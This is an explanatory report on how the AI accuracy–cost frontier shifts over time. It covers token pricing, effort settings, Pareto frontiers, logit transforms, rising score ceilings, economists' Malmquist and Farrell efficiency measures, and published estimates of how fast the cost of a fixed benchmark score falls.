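# Measuring how the AI accuracy–cost frontier shifts over time

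## What the accuracy–cost frontier is

The accuracy–cost frontier is the highest score that AI models available on a given date can achieve at each level of spending per task. On a graph with cost on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis, it is the upper-left edge of the points representing the models. The frontier moves as developers release new models and cut their prices. A score that cost a dollar per task last year may cost ten cents now, and models may now reach scores that none could reach last year at any price.

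### Scores, tokens and prices

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right or of points it earns. For example, *Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) tests 73 models on 50 questions about analog circuits, running each question three times per model, and uses another model to grade the answers against a rubric. It also calculates the cost of each model's 150 answers.

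That cost depends first on the number of tokens, the fragments in which a language model reads and writes text. A token is typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for its Claude models, puts an average 10-kilobyte web page at about 2,500 tokens. Providers quote prices per million tokens and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. The small Claude Haiku 5.5 costs one-eightieth as much, $0.10 and $0.50, for prompts of ordinary length. On the mid-priced Claude Opus 5.5 ($4 and $20), a coding session that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000 costs 50 cents, with 20 cents for input and 30 cents for output.

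Much of the output is text that the user never sees. A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers, and OpenAI hides these reasoning tokens but bills them as output. Depending on the problem, a model may use a few hundred reasoning tokens or tens of thousands. Two models with the same price per token can therefore have very different costs per task. On the circuit questions, Zhang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrote about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as Gemini 4 Argon, at the same price per token. Finding the cost of a task therefore requires running it, counting the tokens and multiplying by the price per token.

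### One model, many scores

Users can choose how much reasoning they pay for. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, describes a setting with five levels, from "low" to "max". At lower levels, the model thinks less and makes fewer calls to outside tools. The setting influences token use but doesn't strictly limit it, so the model still reasons more about a difficult question than an easy one at the same level.

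This means that a model has a curve s(x) instead of a single score, where s(x) is the score it reaches when the user spends x per task. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, gives points on two such curves. On the 50 hardest tasks of FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.5% at low effort for $5.35 per task and 30.9% at max effort for $19.00, so its reported score can vary nearly threefold depending on the effort level. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Claude Fable 5.1 went from about 53% at $0.30 per question to about 61% at $2.23. On this second benchmark, the last step up to max effort added 46% to the cost but only half a point to the score, which is within the noise between runs.

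Besides raising effort, a user can spend more by running the same question many times and taking a vote, or by letting the model try again after a wrong answer. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, describes such methods in *Which AI reasoning model is best* and observes that combining them raises accuracy but sharply reduces efficiency. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses a line to connect a model's results at several reasoning levels, and these lines typically flatten out.

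One set of long runs can also produce a whole curve. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models budgets of millions of tokens and recorded the token count at which each run first reached its best score. A run counts as zero before that point and as its best score afterwards. The average over all runs at one million tokens is then the score for a budget of one million. This method is somewhat generous because it counts a run's best submission even when the model couldn't tell which one was best. In runs where the model got no feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission.

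Spending more can lower a score. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Claude Opus 5's score on FrontierCode dropped at max effort. The benchmark penalizes unnecessary changes to code, and its developer Cheng-Yuan Lee gave an example in which the model changed one character at the lowest effort but rewrote 34 surrounding lines at "xhigh", the level below max. Such a drop doesn't lower the frontier, because a buyer with a larger budget can still use the cheaper setting.

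### From many models to one frontier

Suppose that five invented models are on sale, each with one setting:

| Model | Cost per task | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $0.10 | 40% |
| B | $0.50 | 60% |
| C | $1.00 | 55% |
| D | $2.00 | 64% |
| E | $5.00 | 84% |

Model C costs twice as much as B and scores lower, so a buyer who cares only about score and cost has no reason to choose it. The other four are Pareto models, meaning that no other available model beats any of them on both score and cost. If a model has several effort settings, each setting is a separate point on the plot, and the model may well be on the frontier at low effort and below it at high effort.

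It remains to join the points, and here practice differs. The cautious way is a staircase: $2.00 buys 64%, and so does every budget up to $4.99. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of teaching, instead draws the convex upper hull, the line a string would take if one stretched it over the top of the points. One can justify the hull by mixing models. Send a random two-thirds of the tasks to B and one-third to E, and the average cost is $2.00 while the average score is 68%. That beats D, which drops off the hull although it is a Pareto model. The choice matters when one reads off a cost: a score of 68% costs $2.00 on the hull and $5.00 on the staircase, from the same five models. (The mixing argument also needs an ordinary cost axis. On a logarithmic one, where each equal step multiplies the cost by the same factor, a straight line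 between two models does not show what a mixture would cost.)

Real frontiers tend to be steep and then flat. On the circuit questions, about 88% accuracy cost under $3 for all 150 answers, about 95% cost about $8, and the last 3.5 points to the top score cost another $20. Several of the most expensive models cost more than twice as much as the leader without beating it, so they are in the same position as model C. The flattening is more extreme in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), where the task is to identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, reached 92.4% at about $35 per million items. GPT-5.5 had the best score, 95.6%, at $10,700 per million, roughly 300 times the price for about three more points.

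Three readings of the frontier recur in everything that follows:

- **Cost at a fixed score** is the least spending that reaches a chosen score. In the invented market, on the staircase, 60% costs $0.50 and 80% costs $5.00. No amount of money buys 90%.
- **Score at a fixed budget** is the best score that a chosen spending level buys. A budget of $1.00 buys 60%, from model B, with half the money left over.
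- **The ceiling** is the score that further spending no longer raises, or the score at the largest budget tested if no plateau is in sight. Here it is 84%, though E might do better at $50 per task if someone tried.

The ceiling is the hardest of these to measure, because it depends on how large a budget the testers tried. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat when its slope over the last doubling of the budget is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that rule, all six models they tested on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, had flattened within 16,000 tokens. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. They also warn that an apparent plateau may come from a time limit or a cap on the number of turns set by the testers.

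### The logit

Percentage points are an awkward measure of progress near 100%. A nine-point gain from 50% to 59% removes less than a fifth of a model's errors, while one from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of them. Researchers who fit trends therefore often convert the score p, a fraction between 0 and 1, into its logit, ln(p/(1−p)), which is the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. A score of 50% has even odds and a logit of 0. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1 and the logit is 2.20, and at 99% the odds are 99 to 1 and the logit is 4.60. On this scale, the gain from 90% to 99% is slightly larger than the gain from 50% to 90%.

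Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, have a second reason for using the logit. Earlier work found that scores follow an S-shaped curve as computation grows. They rise slowly at first, then roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation, then slowly again as they near 100%. The logit turns this curve into a straight line, which a simple regression can fit. The drawback is that the logit is sensitive to small changes in scores near 0% or 100%, and a perfect score has no finite logit. On a test of 100 questions, one more right answer adds 0.04 to the logit at 50% but 0.70 at 98%, so a single flawed question can matter a good deal for a model near the top.

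### What to count as cost

So far cost has meant dollars, because that is what buyers care about. But a price includes the seller's profit margin, so competition can lower it even when the technology hasn't improved. Price also depends on how long the buyer will wait. Anthropic charges half price for Fable 5.2 tokens when customers accept delayed processing, and double for a fast mode that generates them up to 2.5 times as quickly. To address the problem of margins, Gundlach and colleagues separately analyze open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Because any company can offer these models, the researchers expect their prices to stay close to the cost of the hardware.

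Dollar figures also need a date. Zhang and colleagues priced every model, including those from 2024, at the list prices of 10 November 2026. Gundlach and colleagues collected old price lists and treated each price change as a new data point. Using a single day's prices misses any price cuts after a model's release, so it may understate how much a given score used to cost.

McFadyen and colleagues count tokens, which avoids the problem of margins. However, token counts don't reflect the fact that a token from a very large model takes far more computation than one from a small model. The amount of text in a token also varies. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Pricing*, the newer Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than their predecessors did, so the price per page would rise by about 30% even if the price per token stayed the same.

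Computation, the number of arithmetic operations performed, comes closest to measuring technical efficiency. It leaves out changes in hardware prices, and outsiders usually cannot count it for closed models because the companies do not publish the models' sizes. Time matters to anyone waiting for an answer, but it does not account for parallel work. Running a hundred attempts at once takes about as long as running one and costs a hundred times as much.

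### Two movements

An early statement of how such a frontier moves concerned the cost of training a model, which its developer pays once, where inference cost recurs with every task. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, adapted an earlier analysis of how AI systems come to need less data. Their model has two steps. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations of computing, and a budget of b operations yields a performance of f_a(b). Chaining the two gives the performance that money buys:

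f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

Better hardware raises f_h and better methods raise f_a, so f_c rises over time for any given investment. This has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given performance takes less investment over time, which shifts the curve to the left. The *performance effect* is that a given investment yields higher performance over time, which shifts the curve upward. Pilz and colleagues illustrate the access effect with an image classifier that reaches 93% accuracy on ImageNet. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold, or nearly fourfold a year. They also draw conclusions about who would reach dangerous capabilities first and how those capabilities would spread.

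The same two shifts apply to inference cost, with benchmark scores on the vertical axis instead of the direct measures, such as prediction error, that Pilz and colleagues had in mind. On a smoothly rising curve, the two effects describe the same shift. They differ where the curve has a flat top, and Pilz and colleagues note that a limit on performance dampens the second effect. If a sixth model joins the invented market and scores 84% for $1.00, the cost of 84% falls to a fifth, and the score that $1.00 buys rises from 60% to 84%. The ceiling doesn't move, so a buyer with $5.00 to spend saves money but gets no higher score. If the new model had instead scored 95% for $20, the ceiling would have risen by 11 points, but buyers with budgets of $5.00 or less would have gained nothing.

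A forecast of "progress" could refer to either of these movements. How fast is each one, and which does a forecaster need?

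## How falling cost and a rising ceiling are separated

### When the two movements are one

Whether one can tell the two movements apart depends on the shape of the frontier. Take first a frontier with no flat top. Let s be the best score that x dollars per task will buy t years from now, and suppose that

logit s = a + g·t + b·ln x

Here a sets the starting level, and g is how many logits the score at a fixed budget gains each year. The slope b is how many logits the score gains when spending is multiplied by e, about 2.7. Suppose a = 0, g = 0.7 and b = 0.6. (These numbers and those in the ceiling example below are invented.) A dollar then buys a score of 50% today and 67% in a year, because a logit of 0.7 corresponds to 67%.

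The fall in cost is measured at a fixed score s. If s doesn't change, g·t + b·ln x doesn't change either, so ln x must fall by g/b each year. Cost therefore falls by a factor of e^(g/b) a year, which here is e^(0.7/0.6), or 3.2. A score of 50% that costs $1 today will cost $0.31 in a year. The factor is the same at every score, so the cost of scoring 90% falls from $38.94 to $12.13 over the same year. The rise from 50% to 67% for a dollar and the 3.2-fold fall in cost at any score describe the same progress, and anyone who knows b can convert one into the other.

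The conversion is very sensitive to b. Martin's figures for two Claude models, quoted earlier, imply a b of about 1.0 on FrontierCode and about 0.16 on Humanity's Last Exam, though each slope rests on only two points. If the frontiers on both benchmarks had these slopes and rose by the same 0.7 logits in a year, the cost of a fixed score would fall about twofold on FrontierCode and roughly 70-fold on Humanity's Last Exam. A very large reduction factor may therefore mean only that extra spending raises scores little on that test, so that last year's models would have needed far more spending to match a modest improvement.

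### A ceiling that rises

Now give the frontier a flat top:

s = c·σ(0.7t + 0.6·ln x)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) undoes the logit, turning any number back into a fraction between 0 and 1, and c is the ceiling. Let c rise from 0.6 to 0.8 over the year. A dollar buys 30% at the start and 53.5% at the end. The cost of a fixed score now falls at a different rate for each score:

| Score | Cost at the start | Cost a year later | Annual reduction factor |
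| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $0.068 | $0.012 | 5.6× |
| 30% | $1.00 | $0.13 | 7.5× |
| 50% | $14.62 | $0.73 | 20× |
| 59% | $894 | $1.74 | 513× |
| 70% | no price | $7.98 | undefined |

A little algebra shows where the differences come from. For any score s below the old ceiling c₀, with c₁ as the new ceiling, the annual reduction factor is

e^(g/b) × ((c₁ − s)/(c₀ − s))^(1/b)

The first part is 3.2 at every score, as before. The second part comes entirely from the rise in the ceiling. It is 1.8 at a score of 10% and 6.2 at 50%, and it grows without limit as s approaches the old ceiling, where even a small gain used to cost an enormous amount. A score of 70% had no earlier price, so the factor is undefined there. Even at the lowest scores, the cost falls 5.2-fold rather than 3.2-fold, because a higher ceiling lifts the whole curve in this formula.

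A single "rate of cost decline" depends on the chosen score, and part of the decline comes from the rising ceiling. On a logarithmic scale, the rising ceiling accounts for about a third of the fall in cost at a score of 10% and three-fifths at a score of 50%. Observed prices have also tended to fall faster at higher scores, and the rising ceiling is one possible reason.

Ignoring the ceiling can produce a badly wrong rate even when the fit looks very good. Suppose an analyst has scores for only two budgets, $1 and $100. The frontier in the example gives 30% and 56% at the start, and 53.5% and 78% a year later. In logits, both scores have risen by 0.98, and the slope between the two budgets is 0.24 in both years. The formula without a ceiling fits all four scores almost perfectly, and the conversion e^(g/b) gives a cost reduction of about 60× a year at every score. The true factor is 7.5×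 at a score of 30% and reaches 60× only near 56%. A third budget would have exposed the error, because at $10 the fitted line predicts a starting score of 43%, while the frontier is at 48%.

Researchers who control the experiment can separate the two movements much more cleanly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve of the same form to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. Their horizontal axis is the computation C spent on this training, so the results don't concern inference cost. The curve is

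R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held out from training and R₀ is that share at the start. A is the ceiling, B sets the steepness, and C_mid is the computation that achieves half of the total gain. If R₀ is zero, this is the formula above with A in place of c and B in place of b, and a fall in C_mid shifts the curve to the left.

Khatri and colleagues then varied parts of the training method, using mathematics problems and a model with 8 billion parameters. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Scheduling the work so that processors were idle less often made training much more efficient but hardly changed A. Some methods that performed better with little computation performed worse with a lot. For their final recipe, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours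 of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. This suggests that researchers can sometimes estimate a ceiling before reaching it. This is harder for someone comparing models on the market, because successive models differ in many ways at once.

### Dividing a gain between the two

In the ceiling example, the score that $1 buys rises by 23.5 points, from 30% to 53.5%. This gain has to be divided between the rising ceiling and efficiency, the leftward shift that makes every score 3.2 times cheaper.

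If the ceiling rises first, the score goes from 30% to 40%, so the ceiling accounts for 10.0 points of the gain and efficiency for the other 13.5. If efficiency improves first, the score goes from 30% to 40.1%, which leaves 13.4 points for the ceiling. The ceiling's share of the same gain is therefore 43% or 57%, depending on the order. The difference of about 3.4 points exists only when both changes happen, because a higher ceiling adds more to the score of a buyer who is already close to it.

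One remedy is to average the two orders, which gives 11.7 points to the ceiling and 11.8 to efficiency. With more than two causes, one can average over every possible order, which is called the Shapley decomposition. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) uses it to divide growth in output among capital, labour, energy and the technologies that make each of them more productive. The parts add up exactly to the total and don't depend on an arbitrary order. The average is still a convention, though, and it hides how much the ceiling's share varies with the order, from 10.0 to 13.4 points.

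The split between falling cost and a rising ceiling often depends more on the budget than on the order. At $100 per task, the score rises by 21.1 points over the year, and the ceiling accounts for 18.8 or 19.4 of them, depending on the order. At one cent per task, the score rises by 5.5 points. The ceiling accounts for 1.2 or 2.3 of those, and falling cost accounts for the rest.

The order of the changes doesn't affect the reduction factor here. At a score of 50%, the factor is 3.2 × 6.2 either way, provided b stays at 0.6. If newer models also got more or less out of each extra dollar, the order would matter for cost too.

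### How economists measure a moving frontier

Economists faced similar questions about farms, banks and whole countries. *The Tale of Two Research Communities* (Førsund and Sarafoglou, 2003) traces much of this work to a 1957 paper by Michael Farrell. Farrell compared producers with the best practice anyone had achieved, whereas most earlier statistical work had looked at average performance. He drew the frontier as straight segments fitted closely around the data, and applied the method to American agriculture, state by state. He defined a farm's technical efficiency as the quantity of inputs that best practice would need for the same output, divided by the quantity the farm used. He separately measured price efficiency, or whether the mix of inputs was the cheapest at current prices.

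One can also reverse the first measure and ask how much more output best practice would get from the same inputs. Førsund (2015), in *Productivity Interpretations of the Farrell Efficiency Measures and the Malmquist Index*, explains that the two versions agree under constant returns to scale, where doubling the inputs doubles the output. AI frontiers are far from constant returns. In the ceiling example, a model that scores 30% for $1 and is still sold unchanged a year later is then 13% efficient on cost, because a newer model gets the same score for 13 cents, and 56% efficient on score, because a newer model gets 53.5% for the same dollar.

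Førsund also gives a rule for converting between the input and output measures. The output measure equals the input measure raised to the power ε, where ε is the average percentage rise in output from 1% more input along the frontier. Here ε is about 0.29. The rule serves the same purpose for scores as e^(g/b) does for logits, and it has the same weakness, because ε changes as the curve flattens.

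The Malmquist index extends this approach to changes over time. It divides a producer's change in productivity into catching up with the frontier and the shift of the frontier itself. *Productivity Growth, Technical Progress, and Efficiency Change in Industrialized Countries* (Fare, Grosskopf and colleagues, 1994) applied the index to 17 countries over 1979–88 and found that all of US productivity growth came from the shifting frontier, while almost half of Japan's came from catching up. Falling cost and a rising ceiling are both movements of the frontier, so this division doesn't separate them, but the index's method of dealing with an arbitrary starting point still applies.

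An economist can measure the frontier's shift from a producer's position in the first period or in the second. Färe, Grifell-Tatjé and colleagues, in *Biased Technical Change and the Malmquist Productivity Index*, point out that the two answers can differ, even on whether productivity rose or fell. The usual remedy is the geometric mean, the square root of their product. If a buyer in the ceiling example pays for a score of 30% in the first year and 50% in the second, the frontier moved by 7.5× at the old score and 20× at the new one, and the geometric mean is about 12×. (*Operational Research* (2023), a review of methods, describes a related indicator that uses an ordinary average and adds up the parts, which is closer to the averaging of points above.) But averaging doesn't help a buyer who moves up to 70%, because that score had no price in the first year, so the shift at that score can't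 be calculated.

Førsund also warns that if the base periods are averaged in this way, the yearly figures no longer multiply to give the figure for several years, and that the parts of the index are not necessarily causes. He quotes the 1982 paper that introduced the division, which calls technological progress and efficiency change "not neatly separable either in theory or in practice". The same caution applies to the ceiling and efficiency, since one change in training could easily improve both.

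*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) applies the Malmquist index to language models, using token prices as the input and a rough quality score from 0 to 100 as the output. The frontier shifts by a factor of 4.13 between the first and last quarters of 2024. Over the following year the factor is 1.00, meaning the frontier didn't move, but this doesn't mean there was no progress that year.

Du assumes constant returns, so a model with half the quality at half the price counts as equally efficient. The best ratio of quality to price therefore sets the whole frontier, and a much better model at a high price cannot move it. In March 2026, only two of 318 models were on the frontier, both priced at $0.01 per million tokens.

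Du also reports that between early 2023 and late 2025, the cost of a given quality fell by 99.3%, or about 140-fold, while the quality available at a given price rose by 46.7%. Under constant returns, cost and quality would have changed by the same factor, so the gap is evidence against that assumption.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025), another adaptation of Farrell's frontier, deals with scores that had no price. It divides the cost of one attempt at a problem by the chance that the attempt succeeds, which gives the expected cost of one correct answer if attempts are independent. That cost is infinite when no model can solve the problem, so the paper adds a human expert to the options, and the cheapest option then always has a finite price. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, a correct answer cost $14.01 on average when the options were GPT-4o and an expert,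 and $2.03 when they were o3-mini and an expert. This method measures both falling cost and a rising ceiling in dollars, but the result depends on what the expert charges, and a fall in cost may mean either a cheaper model or a model replacing a person.

### What a single number can describe

There are several ways to reduce a model's or a frontier's whole curve to one number. Most evaluations report the score at a fixed budget. Others report the score where the curve levels off, or the cost of a fixed score. One can also report the returns to spending, meaning how much the score rises as the budget grows. Finally, one can put a dollar value on a correct answer, let the buyer choose the best budget, and subtract the cost from the score. Applied to the ceiling example, these measures give very different impressions of the same year:

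| Measure | At the start | A year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score at $1 | 30% | 53.5% |
| Ceiling | 60% | 80% |
| Cost of a 50% score | $14.62 | $0.73 |
| Gain from raising the budget from $1 to $10 | 18 points | 18 points |
| Score net of cost, if a correct answer is worth $10 | 20% | 43% |

The last row accounts for both score and cost, but it depends on the value assigned to a correct answer. The returns to spending between $1 and $10 barely change, while everything else changes.

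The score at a fixed budget is enough when curves level off early, because any reasonable budget then gives nearly the same result. The cost of a fixed score is enough when new models shift the whole curve to the left by a single factor k, meaning they achieve with x dollars what the old ones achieved with k·x, at every x. The choice of score then makes no difference. The first example in this section meets the second condition, with k = 3.2, but the ceiling example doesn't.

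Färe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the Malmquist index, whose two base periods are guaranteed to give the same result only if the frontier shifts by one common factor. They had often found that the frontiers of different years crossed among Spanish savings banks, so they added a term for the unevenness of the shift. They call the conditions for an even shift stringent and expect the extra term to matter in practice. It probably matters for AI too, because McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks, and solving them more reliably, rather than by using fewer tokens.

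## Measuring how fast a fixed score gets cheaper

Published estimates of how much cheaper a fixed score becomes in a year range from 1.2× to 32,000×. The extremes come from unusual cases, but even careful studies of the same exam differ tenfold. They define cost differently, follow different scores and include different models.

The crudest measure is the list price of a token, with no adjustment for quality. Du compares GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens in June 2020, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 in February 2025, a 600-fold fall, or 3.9× a year. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, starts from the same $60 but ends with GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model of July 2026, at $1 per million input tokens, a 60-fold fall, or about 2× a year. Neither figure measures the fall in the cost of a fixed score, because both later models are far better than GPT-3.

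### Price per token at a fixed score

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Snodin and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, holds the score fixed. Each time a model set a new record on one of six benchmarks, that record became a threshold. The researchers then went through the later models in order of release. They kept each one that reached the threshold at a lower price than every earlier model that had reached it. Finally, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the prices:

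ln P = α − r·t

Here P is the price per million tokens, counting three input tokens for every output token, and t is time in years. The annual reduction factor is e^r. They reported a trend only if it had at least four models.

One threshold was GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. Six models make up the trend:

| Model | Release | Price per million tokens | Score |
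| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

The fitted line falls by 40× a year. It starts at $53 and ends at $0.08, so it overshoots the real prices at both ends, and the fall from the first price to the last works out at 27× a year. The decline was also far from steady. The price fell 288-fold in the first 14 months and by 8% in the next seven. (A score of 33% is not much of an achievement either, since guessing among four options gives 25%.)

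Across all benchmarks and thresholds, Cottier and colleagues found rates from 9× to 900× a year, with a median of 50×. The slowest trend, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on the programming test HumanEval, covers 18 months. The fastest, for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, covers only seven months and four models, and depends heavily on the last of them, Microsoft's small model Phi 4.

Phi 4 scored 53%, exactly the threshold. If it had scored a point lower, it would have dropped out, and DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash would have taken its place over the following two months. Refitting the line to their prices gives about 150× a year instead of 900×. One point is well within the noise. When Cottier and colleagues compared 33 GPQA Diamond results with another organisation's results for the same models, the scores differed by 2.9 points on average.

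The main weakness of this method is that it leaves out how many tokens a model uses, so Cottier and colleagues excluded reasoning models. They also recalculated six of their trends using the cost of the whole evaluation. In the trend with the largest discrepancy, evaluation cost fell 200× a year and token price fell 400×. This check is reassuring for the models they included, but it doesn't cover the reasoning models that now dominate the upper part of the frontier.

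### The price of a whole benchmark run

Gundlach and colleagues count every token, including those spent on reasoning. They multiply the tokens a model used on a benchmark by the lowest prices on offer at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA Diamond this gave them 138 prices for 93 models. Instead of following one threshold at a time, they fit a single equation to the whole sample:

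ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t

The second term allows for the fact that better models cost more, and β₂ then measures how the cost of a given score changes each year. The annual reduction factor is e^(−β₂). They estimated it for all models and for Pareto models, meaning here those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost:

| Benchmark | All models | Pareto models | 90% interval, Pareto models |
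| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.8× | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× |
| AIME (practice versions of a mathematics contest) | 7.0× | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 1.6× | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× |

A factor of 1 means no change, so the result for SWE-bench Verified, which is based on 13 data points, is compatible with no progress.

The rate rises when the sample is limited to Pareto models because the filter removes new models that cost more than an existing model with the same or a better score. Suppose four models all score 60%. In the first year, one is released at $2.00 and a later one at $1.00. In the second year, the new models cost $0.20 and $1.60. A regression on the logarithm of price compares geometric means, so with all four models the cost falls from $1.41 to $0.57, a factor of 2.5. The filter removes only the $1.60 model, because a cheaper one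 already exists, and the cost then falls from $1.41 to $0.20, a factor of 7.1.

For a buyer who always picks the cheapest model, the true price drop is from $1.00 to $0.20, or 5×. The full sample understates the rate because it includes later models that this buyer would ignore, which the filter correctly removes. The filtered sample overstates the rate because it keeps the overpriced $2.00 model, which came first and so had no earlier model to be compared with. It is unclear how much such early models distort the results in the real data, but the filter raises the rate from 1.2× to 4.6× among open-weight models on GPQA Diamond.

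Gundlach and colleagues don't conclude that the other models are improving more slowly. Those models' developers may have had other goals, such as speed or skills that these benchmarks don't test.

The equation also wrongly assumes that cost falls by the same factor at every score. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped the GPQA Diamond results into score bands and followed the cheapest models in each, the cost fell by 1.7× a year in the lowest band and 31× in the highest. A rising ceiling would produce this pattern, as the previous section showed. Between 40% and 60%, the price dropped so suddenly that no line fitted well, and the researchers suspect that competition caused the drop. The 5.3× figure is best read as an average over scores whose costs fell at very different rates.

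The estimate also depends on which variable least squares is used to predict. Gundlach and colleagues predict cost from score and date, but elsewhere in the paper they predict score from cost and date. In that second regression, for the same Pareto models on GPQA Diamond, the score rises by 0.68 logits a year at a fixed cost and by 0.57 logits for each tenfold increase in cost. (The paper writes only "log", but its two sets of results agree only if this regression uses base 10.) In the previous section's notation, g is 0.68 and b is 0.57/ln 10, or 0.25. The conversion e^(g/b) then gives about 16× a year instead of 5.3×. On AIME it gives 29× instead of 11.7×.

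Both fits use the same data, but a regression attributes all of the scatter to the variable it predicts. The first version therefore understates how steeply cost rises with score. It adjusts too little for the newer models' higher scores, so the fall in cost looks smaller than it was. The second version has the opposite bias. Both variables surely contain noise, so the true rate probably lies between the two estimates.

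*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the open-weight version of this estimate, adjusted for hardware, but describes it as less than ideal. The estimate covers only two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period.

### Why the first two methods disagree

Gundlach and colleagues give three explanations for finding much lower rates than Cottier and colleagues. The first is that they count tokens, and newer models use more of them. This probably explains part of the gap, although the check on evaluation cost suggests a factor of about two at most for models that don't reason at length.

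The second is timing, since their data begin in April 2024 and prices may have fallen unusually fast before then, when the technology was new. Cottier and colleagues found the reverse. Their fastest trends all began after January 2024, and removing the earlier data raised the median rate from 50× to 200×.

The third explanation, that Gundlach and colleagues have almost ten times as many models per benchmark, is more convincing. A line fitted to four to eight prices can easily depend on a single release, as the Phi 4 example shows.

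The choice of starting point may matter even more. Cottier and colleagues start each trend with the model that set the record, and a record score is usually expensive when a model first reaches it. A pooled regression also includes the many scores that cheap models had reached long before. In the highest score band, Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 31× is well within the range that Cottier and colleagues found.

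### The cost of a correct answer

Erol and colleagues track the cost-of-pass, the expected cost of one correct answer, with a human expert among the options. They average the cost of the cheapest option for each problem and follow this average from May 2024 to February 2025 as ten models come out. They then fit a curve that decays towards a floor:

V(t) = a·e^(−bt) + c

With t in months, the decaying part halves every ln 2/b months. The halving time was 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 7.1 months on the 2024 AIME. At these rates, the decaying part shrinks in a year by a factor of 2^(12/2.6), or 24.5, on MATH-500 and by a factor of 3.2 on the AIME.

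These factors apply only to the decaying part of the cost. If that part, a, starts at $9 and the constant part, c, is $1, the initial cost is $10. After a year of halving every 2.6 months, the decaying part is $0.37 and the total is $1.37. The cost of a correct answer has fallen 7.3-fold, not 24.5-fold, and it can never fall below $1. The full-year figures are also extrapolations, since the data cover nine months.

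The human expert is a bigger problem for anyone comparing these rates with others. The AIME averages given earlier, $14.01 with GPT-4o and $2.03 with o3-mini, are consistent with the expert charging $20 for each problem the model can't solve, out of 30, and the model adding a few cents to the average. Almost all of the paper's other AIME results fit the same pattern. On that reading, GPT-4o left 21 problems to the expert and o3-mini left three, so the expert accounts for $14.00 of the first average and $2.00 of the second.

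Almost all of the saving therefore came from models solving more problems rather than from cheaper tokens. The 3.2× rate is mostly a rise in the attainable score, expressed in dollars. It can't be compared directly with Gundlach and colleagues' 11.7×, even though both concern the AIME. The method also assumes that the buyer knows in advance which model is cheapest for each problem, so every average is somewhat lower than what a real buyer would pay.

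### Running old and new models on the same tasks

Another approach is to rerun old models alongside new ones, with the same prompts and marking, and record the cost of each run. WeirdML consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code, sees how well it performed and tries again, with up to five attempts in total. In the summer of 2025, its developers ran all the major models still on sale. GPT-4's score had cost about $0.60 per task in June 2023. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, matched that score for $0.0014 per task, about 1/430 of the cost.

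To estimate a trend, they set score thresholds every five points from 5% to 55% and recorded the cost of the cheapest model above each threshold every month. They divided each cost by the cost when a model first reached that threshold. Fitting one line to all the results gave a halving time of 2.0 months, or a 65-fold drop in cost per year.

The rate again depends on the type of regression. Assigning the scatter to cost gives a halving time of 2.37 months, which is a 33× fall in cost per year. Assigning it to time gives 1.67 months, or 146× per year. The headline figure, which allows for scatter in both, is equivalent to 65× per year. Small differences in halving time therefore produce large differences in the annual factor.

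The same analysis of Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, gave halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, or declines of 31×, 365× and about 3,200× a year. The Aider data cover little more than a year and lack many of the small, cheap models, so these results do little more than confirm that the decline was fast.

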